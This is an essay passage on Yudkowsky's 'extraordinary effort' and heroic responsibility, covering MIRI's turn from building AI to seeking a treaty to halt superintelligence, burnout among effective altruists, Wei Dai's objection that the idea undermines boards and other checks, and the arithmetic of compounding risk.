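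Yudkowsky gave his own verdict on the attempt on 1 April 2022, in a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke. The qualifier is fair, because the post ends by agreeing that it is a joke and then leaving readers to work out whether it is. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had not solved the problem of aligning AI with human interests and that nobody else was going to. He did not regret the attempt, because he thought somebody had needed to make it in case a serious effort was all that the problem required.

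He proposed that people aim to improve humanity's chances even if they expect to lose, and measured "dignity" by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds counts as one point. Going from a 50% to a 67% chance, a gain of 17 percentage points, earns the same one point as going from 0.1% to about 0.2%, a gain of a tenth of a percentage point. People who think the situation is nearly hopeless can therefore still rank projects and see progress.

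The same post makes the 2008 rule stricter. Yudkowsky warns against saying "we're dead anyway" and then betting everything on a wild scheme. In a field as treacherous as AI, he argues, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in practice, and such schemes usually do harm. In the invented example, the unusual route has no advantage left once its chance of success falls from 10% to 2%, and then no H above zero is acceptable. He also rejects lying or breaking one's ethics to save the world, because he thinks this would not in fact save it. So a very bad default does not justify desperate measures, though a reader of the 2008 essay might have thought it did.

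Many readers protested. One commenter, whose reply others praised, said that aiming to die with dignity felt like giving up, whatever the odds, and would push people into useless despair. The commenter preferred to think carefully, make a plan and get to work. Another reader defended Yudkowsky by imagining someone who has devoted his life to building a time machine, cannot bear to notice that it isn't working, and might do better to invent a flying car. A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI thought either attitude could help, depending on the person, and advised readers to try both. One reader said the post had finally convinced them to work on alignment. The argument was mostly over which attitude keeps people working, so it provides little evidence about the odds.

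### From building AI to stopping it

Over the next two years, MIRI changed its first objective to securing an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It wrote in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. A commenter on the update admired the humility the change must have taken.

In *robo's Shortform*, robo (2024) complained that from 2013 to 2023 people worried about AI had tried to stop others from building dangerous systems by researching how to build AI. Most people would have thought of asking governments to make such systems illegal, robo wrote, but this seemed gauche to those worried about AI, and they had no plans ready when the public turned out to be fairly receptive. If this is right, they abandoned ordinary methods before trying them, a mistake that Yudkowsky's 2008 rule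 should have prevented.

Yudkowsky had a reason for not trying them. In an earlier interview with the science writer John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said he could see no reasonable law that would delay AI for long on a planet full of computers. A halt looks more practical if the dangerous systems need many specialised chips. In the summary of its report on AI governance, MIRI proposes monitoring and restricting those chips, limiting the publication of better algorithms and steering key researchers towards safer work.

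In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn* reports their call for a global shutdown. Two months later, MIRI's governance team released a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt dangerous advances until AI development can go ahead safely. In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues say the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that progress in AI could make it less effective and the political will does not yet exist.

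They kept to this position through 2026. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) mentions an op-ed calling on the United States to lead a global halt. In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien gave away a thousand copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026). In November, MIRI launched an advertising campaign. *rcc's Shortform* (2026) objects that the advertisement never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone.

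The treaty proposal keeps half of the 2008 rule. Yudkowsky still refuses to treat the default outcome as settled, and he would answer "governments will never agree" the same way he answered "corporations will build it first". The answer has the same gap, because the need to do something does not show that a treaty is the right thing to do. But he has dropped his condition that a plan must not depend on many people. A treaty needs the governments of the major powers and substantial public support, which the basement was supposed to make unnecessary.

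The methods are also more ordinary than before. Books, op-eds and treaties are the usual ways to change what governments do, though halting an industry's leading work would be an extraordinary result. Using them seems closer to the advice to "keep it ordinary as much as possible" than building a superintelligence in private was.

A halt would carry its own risks. It would delay whatever good advanced AI might do, and The Decoder lists military strikes on rogue data centres among Yudkowsky's more radical proposals. In a LessWrong discussion of the draft treaty, one participant quoted the objection that it has no exit plan, and answered that its governing body could relax the rules once developers produced credible evidence of safety. Governments would at least have to agree to these risks in public, whereas the basement project would have needed only its staff and donors to agree.

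## How the advice goes wrong: exhaustion and harm to others

Extraordinary effort can also harm the person who makes it. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports that losing two of his AI-box games wrecked him for two days. He describes his effort as desperate, which is one level below extraordinary on his scale. He stopped playing because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

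In the same essay he says there is nothing heroic about an effort "more heroic than it has to be", and he tells readers to reduce the strain on themselves if they can. But he also compares the work to walking through concrete, and a reader could easily conclude that work that feels easier than that isn't real effort.

### Mistaking strain for effort

*The Balance Between Hard Work and Exhaustion* draws on its writer's own experience of this mistake. The post describes a "Humanistic Fervor", in which a cause seems so important that no amount of work is enough and people try to overcome exhaustion by willpower. The writer calls working until burnout a "merely desperate effort". After burning out, the writer decided that the right sort of person would have managed to work that hard. The writer then did little beyond what was required and avoided thinking about why the cause had mattered, which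 did more damage than the collapse. The writer was embarrassed by how long it took to see that there was something between overwork and almost no work.

Suppose one person works 70 hours a week for ten weeks, breaks down, and manages only 10 hours a week for the next twenty, for a total of 900 hours. Someone who works a steady 40 hours a week over the same thirty weeks does 1,200. A commenter under the post described the goal as maximising the area under the curve rather than its height. But a person who could keep up 70 hours a week without breaking down would do 2,100, so it matters whether one is exhausted or only a bit tired.

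The post's rough test for this is to start anyway if you are a little tired, using your normal tricks for getting going, and to stop for a few hours or for the day if your brain still feels like mush. Reading with barely any comprehension is a sign of real exhaustion. The test at least relies on what happens when you work rather than on how you feel beforehand.

Another commenter questioned whether extraordinary effort has much to do with long hours. The commenter thinks of it as a burst lasting minutes or hours, in which a person takes social risks, questions beliefs and concentrates on what will work. That is closer to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, because his essay is about going beyond conventional methods and staying late is one of the most familiar.

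The blogger alkjash, who devised the Yoda Timers drill, thinks many people measure effort by how much it hurts. When alkjash studied mathematics in the evenings as a child, alkjash's mother offered a snack and a break at any sign of discomfort, but added hours if the child looked happy for too long. At school and university, classmates signed up for eight courses instead of five and competed in complaining about it. In alkjash's parable, a man throws himself at a closed door until his shoulder bleeds, while a crowd admires his effort and nobody tries the doorknob.

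As a remedy, alkjash proposed two rules: if it hurts, you are probably doing it wrong, and you are not trying your best if you are not happy. One critic pointed out that elite athletes endure a lot of pain, and suggested that intellectual work might benefit from more of it. Another worried about promoting beliefs because they are useful, and would have preferred to phrase the rules as questions. alkjash conceded that the rules were on weaker ground than the original observation, and added a note that they are not mainly claims about what is true.

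The original observation survives the criticism, as a third commenter showed. Suppose there are three ways to reach a goal:

| Method | Pain, out of 10 | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 10% |
| B | 5 | 8% |
| C | 8 | 30% |

Nobody should choose B, because A hurts less and works better. Of the two remaining methods, the more painful is also the more effective, so pain and success go together among sensible choices. But someone who judges methods by how much they hurt will prefer B to A. Athletes who have already discarded the bad training methods may be right to accept pain, but their example doesn't help someone who has not yet compared the methods.

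Alkjash suggests time as a better unit, for instance two blocks of 25 minutes. This at least gives people permission to stop, but it still measures what they put in, so it has the same weakness as trying to try.

### Trying harder and having slack

People can also strain to do better instead of making a plan. The blogger Neel Nanda once agreed on several tasks with a productivity coach and had forgotten all of them by the next session. He felt motivated, or guilty, and resolved to do better, but changed nothing that would make him do the tasks. He calls this pressing the "Try Harder" button. His test is to imagine that two weeks have passed and the task is still not done. If that would not surprise you, you need more than resolve, such as a reminder or a fixed time.

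Readers thought Nanda had overstated his case. One said that trying harder does work when you do it, but you can't do it every day or count on doing it next week. *trying harder works sometimes* defends some exceptions, such as a person who wanted to stop using a computer in bed and work at a desk. Nanda agreed that extra effort is sometimes useful but objected to relying on it, because someone who has to make a special effort every week probably has a badly organised week.

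Another LessWrong idea, slack, helps to explain why strain and extraordinary effort can interfere with each other. LessWrong defines slack as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. It lets people absorb a mistake, look around for opportunities and wait for a better one, instead of having to take what is in front of them. An unfamiliar method usually fails the first few times. Someone who has already committed every hour and every dollar can't absorb those failures, and will tend to go back to the method they know.

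This conflicts somewhat with Yudkowsky's advice to look beyond what one can comfortably spare. The woman who needs $30,000 within three months is right to follow it, but someone who expects to work on a problem for twenty years should hold more back.

### Burnout among effective altruists

Several people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, have described burning out. In one account, the writer spent about two years in a job that kept getting slightly better and then worse again. One morning the writer sat down intending to work and could not. Later, taking out the bins and washing the dishes by the end of the day felt like a major undertaking.

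The writer blames burnout on heroic responsibility, the idea that any problem you can see is yours and that you must make sure it gets solved, not just do your part. The writer doesn't think long hours explain it, because some people work 70 hours a week without burning out when the work gives them enough in return, while others burn out on 35. Most people in a bad job eventually leave, but heroic responsibility keeps some people there. Estimates of enormous impact make any personal sacrifice look justified, and praise from colleagues makes leaving feel like a betrayal. More holidays don't help much, because people rest just enough to return to the same situation. The writer suggests asking whether you could leave if you wanted to, and asking your superiors to plan for your possible departure.

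A former organiser in the movement went further. The organiser had read that about $800 could save a child's life, and reckoned that watching a film instead of raising money for two hours amounted to letting a child die. They ended up working 12 to 14 hours a day and gave up art, old friends and calls home. When this stopped working, they brought back films and dancing to recover for work, and felt worse than before. They were then depressed from 2018 to 2021.

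This complicates the usual advice to rest so that you can do more. The organiser had accepted that advice, and every evening off became another task to do efficiently. It helped the organiser to conclude that the duty to help had no outside source and was really a wish to help, which could exist alongside other wishes. Not everyone will accept that view of ethics, but they can still accept the practical point that rest works badly when a person is always checking whether it is working.

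A commenter in another discussion offered the simpler explanation that people burn out when they feel responsible for more than they can change. This commenter strongly supports heroic responsibility, arguing that some large problems will go unsolved unless somebody tackles them, but warns people against taking on that responsibility for goals they only feel pressured to value.

These accounts are only testimony. The people who burned out also supplied the explanations, and nobody heard from those who took on the same responsibility and were fine. One participant recalled about twenty conversations over five years in which nobody had said burnout wasn't a problem, and many had lost at least a year to it. That sounds high, but there was no figure to compare it with, and another participant noted that social workers also complain of burnout a lot. The idea may also attract people who would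 have worn themselves out anywhere.

### Yudkowsky on staying sane

Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), explains how he copes with expecting the end of the world. He has three methods and doubts that almost anyone else can copy them:

- He dislikes drama. Going mad as doom approaches is a cliché, and as a novelist he declines to write himself that way.
- He remembers that the end of the world is not about him. A person who makes a great show of guilt or despair has found another way to be the subject of the story.
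- He simply decides to stay sane, and does not include a future breakdown in his plans.

For the third method, Yudkowsky says he can sometimes get out of bed by putting an image of himself getting up into the part of his mind that holds his next movements, then letting it happen. He insists the image is a plan, not a prediction, so he isn't lying to himself about how likely he is to get up. He thinks some people fall apart partly because they expect to, and that they can stop including that expectation in their plans.

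All this fits Yudkowsky's 2008 statement that he tried not to dwell on the drama of impossible problems, but it deals more with despair than with exhaustion. The effective altruist at the desk fully intended to start work but could no longer turn that intention into movement. Yudkowsky allows for something like this when he says that a person with a problem in their brain chemistry may need medication rather than clearer thinking.

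One reader objected that avoiding obviously crazy behaviour is the easy part, and that people may have no idea how to respond sanely to the end of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the base plan is to stay still and die quietly, which is already better than going crazy, and that anyone who thinks of a better plan can switch to it. This is a sensible minimum, and it asks much less of people than heroic effort.

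### Heroic responsibility

The phrase "heroic responsibility" comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing in 2010. LessWrong's *Heroic responsibility* defines it as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it onto others. In chapter 75, Harry tells Hermione that reporting bullies to Professor McGonagall does not finish her job, and that if the bullying goes on, it is still her fault. He rejects the excuses that she followed the school rules, that somebody else was in charge, and even that she tried her best.

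The last of these is the lesson of *Trying to Try*. Otherwise heroic responsibility is different from the idea in the 2008 essay, which is about methods. Suppose a nurse thinks a doctor has prescribed ten times the right dose. Her ordinary duty may end when she tells him. Under heroic responsibility, she has to continue until the patient is safe, perhaps by ringing the pharmacist and then the head of the department. Her methods are ordinary. An engineer, by contrast, may solve an assigned problem in a way nobody expected and feel responsible for nothing else. The two are dangerous together, when people take on a job nobody assigned them and use untested methods to do it.

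A commenter on LessWrong objected that hospitals need clear rules about who is responsible for what. If anyone could reopen any decision, the commenter argued, the hospital would stop working, and nobody could be held to account because each person's mistake would equally be the fault of everyone who had failed to stop it. Another critic said that patients' health should not depend on somebody choosing to be heroic. A defender replied that the heroic course is then to improve the system. This reply makes the idea much safer but nearly empty, because being heroic now means doing whatever works best. It also doesn't settle the hard case, in which a person is sure the rules are wrong and the people in charge disagree.

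The idea also doesn't specify what the job should be. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* points out that Martin Luther King and Osama bin Laden both decided that a cause was theirs to lead, and that people who campaign to build houses and neighbours who campaign to stop them do the same. According to the post, readers should judge the goal before they admire the determination.

### Wei Dai's objection

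Judging the goal is not enough if people judge badly. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong contributor, reassessed heroic responsibility in 2025. Another reader had remarked that if many people adopt the idea, a few with destructive values could ruin things for everyone else, because destroying is easier than helping. Dai extended this concern to the much larger group of people with good intentions but biased beliefs.

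Wei Dai thinks this attitude, or an equivalent one from another source, has contributed to the race between companies to build superintelligence. Each company can tell itself that it is saving the world, and together they force the result on people who never agreed to it. He adds that the attitude would seem to justify Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in fighting the board that dismissed him in 2023, if Altman believed the board was obstructing the mission.

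He reasons that people cannot easily correct their own biases, so societies limit the damage with boards, courts, informed consent and the separation of powers. These work only if people obey them even when convinced that they know better. Heroic responsibility gives people a reason to disobey. It also makes their disobedience harder to criticise, since a critic who admires people for getting the job done regardless has less standing to complain that they ignored a board.

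This is a weak explanation of what caused the race, because the companies had billions of dollars to gain and Wei Dai himself acknowledges that the attitude may have arisen independently. It is a stronger reason not to spread the idea, since that argument depends only on the claim that confident people are often wrong.

One participant replied that seeking power differs from taking responsibility, and thought that the heads of AI companies were mostly seeking power. He said that people who take responsibility for a problem tend to turn down money and prestige that do not help, and to keep working on it after others give up, while people who want power move to whatever problem is fashionable. His example of taking responsibility was James Watt, who spent years in poverty before his steam engine changed the world. The participant also preferred narrow kinds of power, such as control over one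 machine, to a fortune that can buy anything, because fewer people will try to manipulate someone whose power is narrow.

Wei Dai answered that Yudkowsky, who invented heroic responsibility, had also proposed building an AI that would take over the world and make it safe. He argued that if this was a misuse of the idea, someone should work out why its own author had misused it. The reply was that building such an AI did not look like a route to money or status when Yudkowsky began. That is true and may clear him of wanting power for its own sake, but it does not answer the objection about bias, because a person can be indifferent to money and still be wrong about what everyone else needs. The signs of responsibility also take years to appear, and by then a company may be too large for its founder to stop.

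Another defender said that Wei Dai was attacking a misunderstanding. In Yudkowsky's version, one must win without breaking ethical rules or reasoning dishonestly. The defender quoted a passage about a character whose "deontology is not for sale at the price point of failure", where deontology means rules one keeps even when breaking them seems advantageous. On this view, a chief executive may fight a board by legal and honest means, as executives often do, and needs no special theory to justify it.

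Yudkowsky does set limits, and he repeated them in "Death with Dignity", but the passage that people quote leaves them out. In it, Harry says there are no excuses and Hermione must do whatever it takes, so a reader who knows only that speech will not learn that some things are off limits. A third participant proposed adding an explicit limit, for instance on actions that a notable group would regard as very harmful on balance. Wei Dai thought this was untried and possibly unworkable, since it again relies on individuals to restrain themselves. *a simple argument for trying less hard* gives his doubt some support. It argues that wanting something distorts a person's picture of the world at a level that conscious attempts to be objective may not reach, though it admits that the case for trying harder may still be stronger overall.

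### FTX and the numbers

When many effective altruists consider how extraordinary effort can harm others, they think first of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give his fortune to the movement's causes, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In a talk to student organisers, one effective altruist argued that the movement had overcorrected in response. The speaker said it now worried about mistakes and hardly at all about missed opportunities, and that it needed more heroic responsibility, combined with non-violence and firm ethical limits.

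A commenter disagreed and said that the record of heroic responsibility was bad even without FTX. The commenter argued that a hundred people who each solve 1% of a problem will solve all of it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem and manages 0.01%, together they solve only 1%. People in this frame of mind also neglect management and maintenance, cut corners that turn out to matter, and talk themselves into bets by saying that a 1% chance would be worth it when the real chance is 0.0001%.

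The speaker answered that far more harm comes from people who take too little responsibility, and that this harm is harder to see because nobody has done anything. Oskar Schindler, by contrast, bribed Nazi officials and saved over a thousand Jews. The speaker thought the disagreement depended on how well things will go by default and how easy it is to do good without causing harm. The commenter was happy for the wider world to become more like effective altruists, and meant the warning only for people who were already effective altruists. This seems to settle much of the dispute, since advice that is good for the apathetic can be bad for people already inclined to overdo it.

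FTX shows that wanting to do enormous good is no safeguard against committing fraud. But it is one case, and it does not show that heroic responsibility caused the fraud, since people without such ideals also commit fraud.

The larger worry is that the risk of serious harm grows as more people follow the same norm. Suppose each person who takes the world's problems into their own hands has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. If ten people do so independently, the chance that none of them causes it is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

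| People acting independently | Risk of 5% each | Risk of 1% each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

To keep the group's total risk at 5%, each of the ten would have to lower their own to about 0.5%. None of them has much reason to notice this, because each sees only their own plan, which is 95% safe. If they all rely on the same mistaken belief, the chance of any harm could be as low as 5%, but then all ten would cause it at once.

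A check by other people lowers the risk of each attempt. If a board stopped half of the harmful plans, the risk from ten people would fall from 40% to about 22%, which is a good reason not to override boards lightly. It would also help if fewer people tried. Secular Solstice's *Does Somebody Have To*, a speech for one of the community's winter gatherings, praises people who see a problem and decide to fix it themselves, then asks them whether somebody really has to do it.
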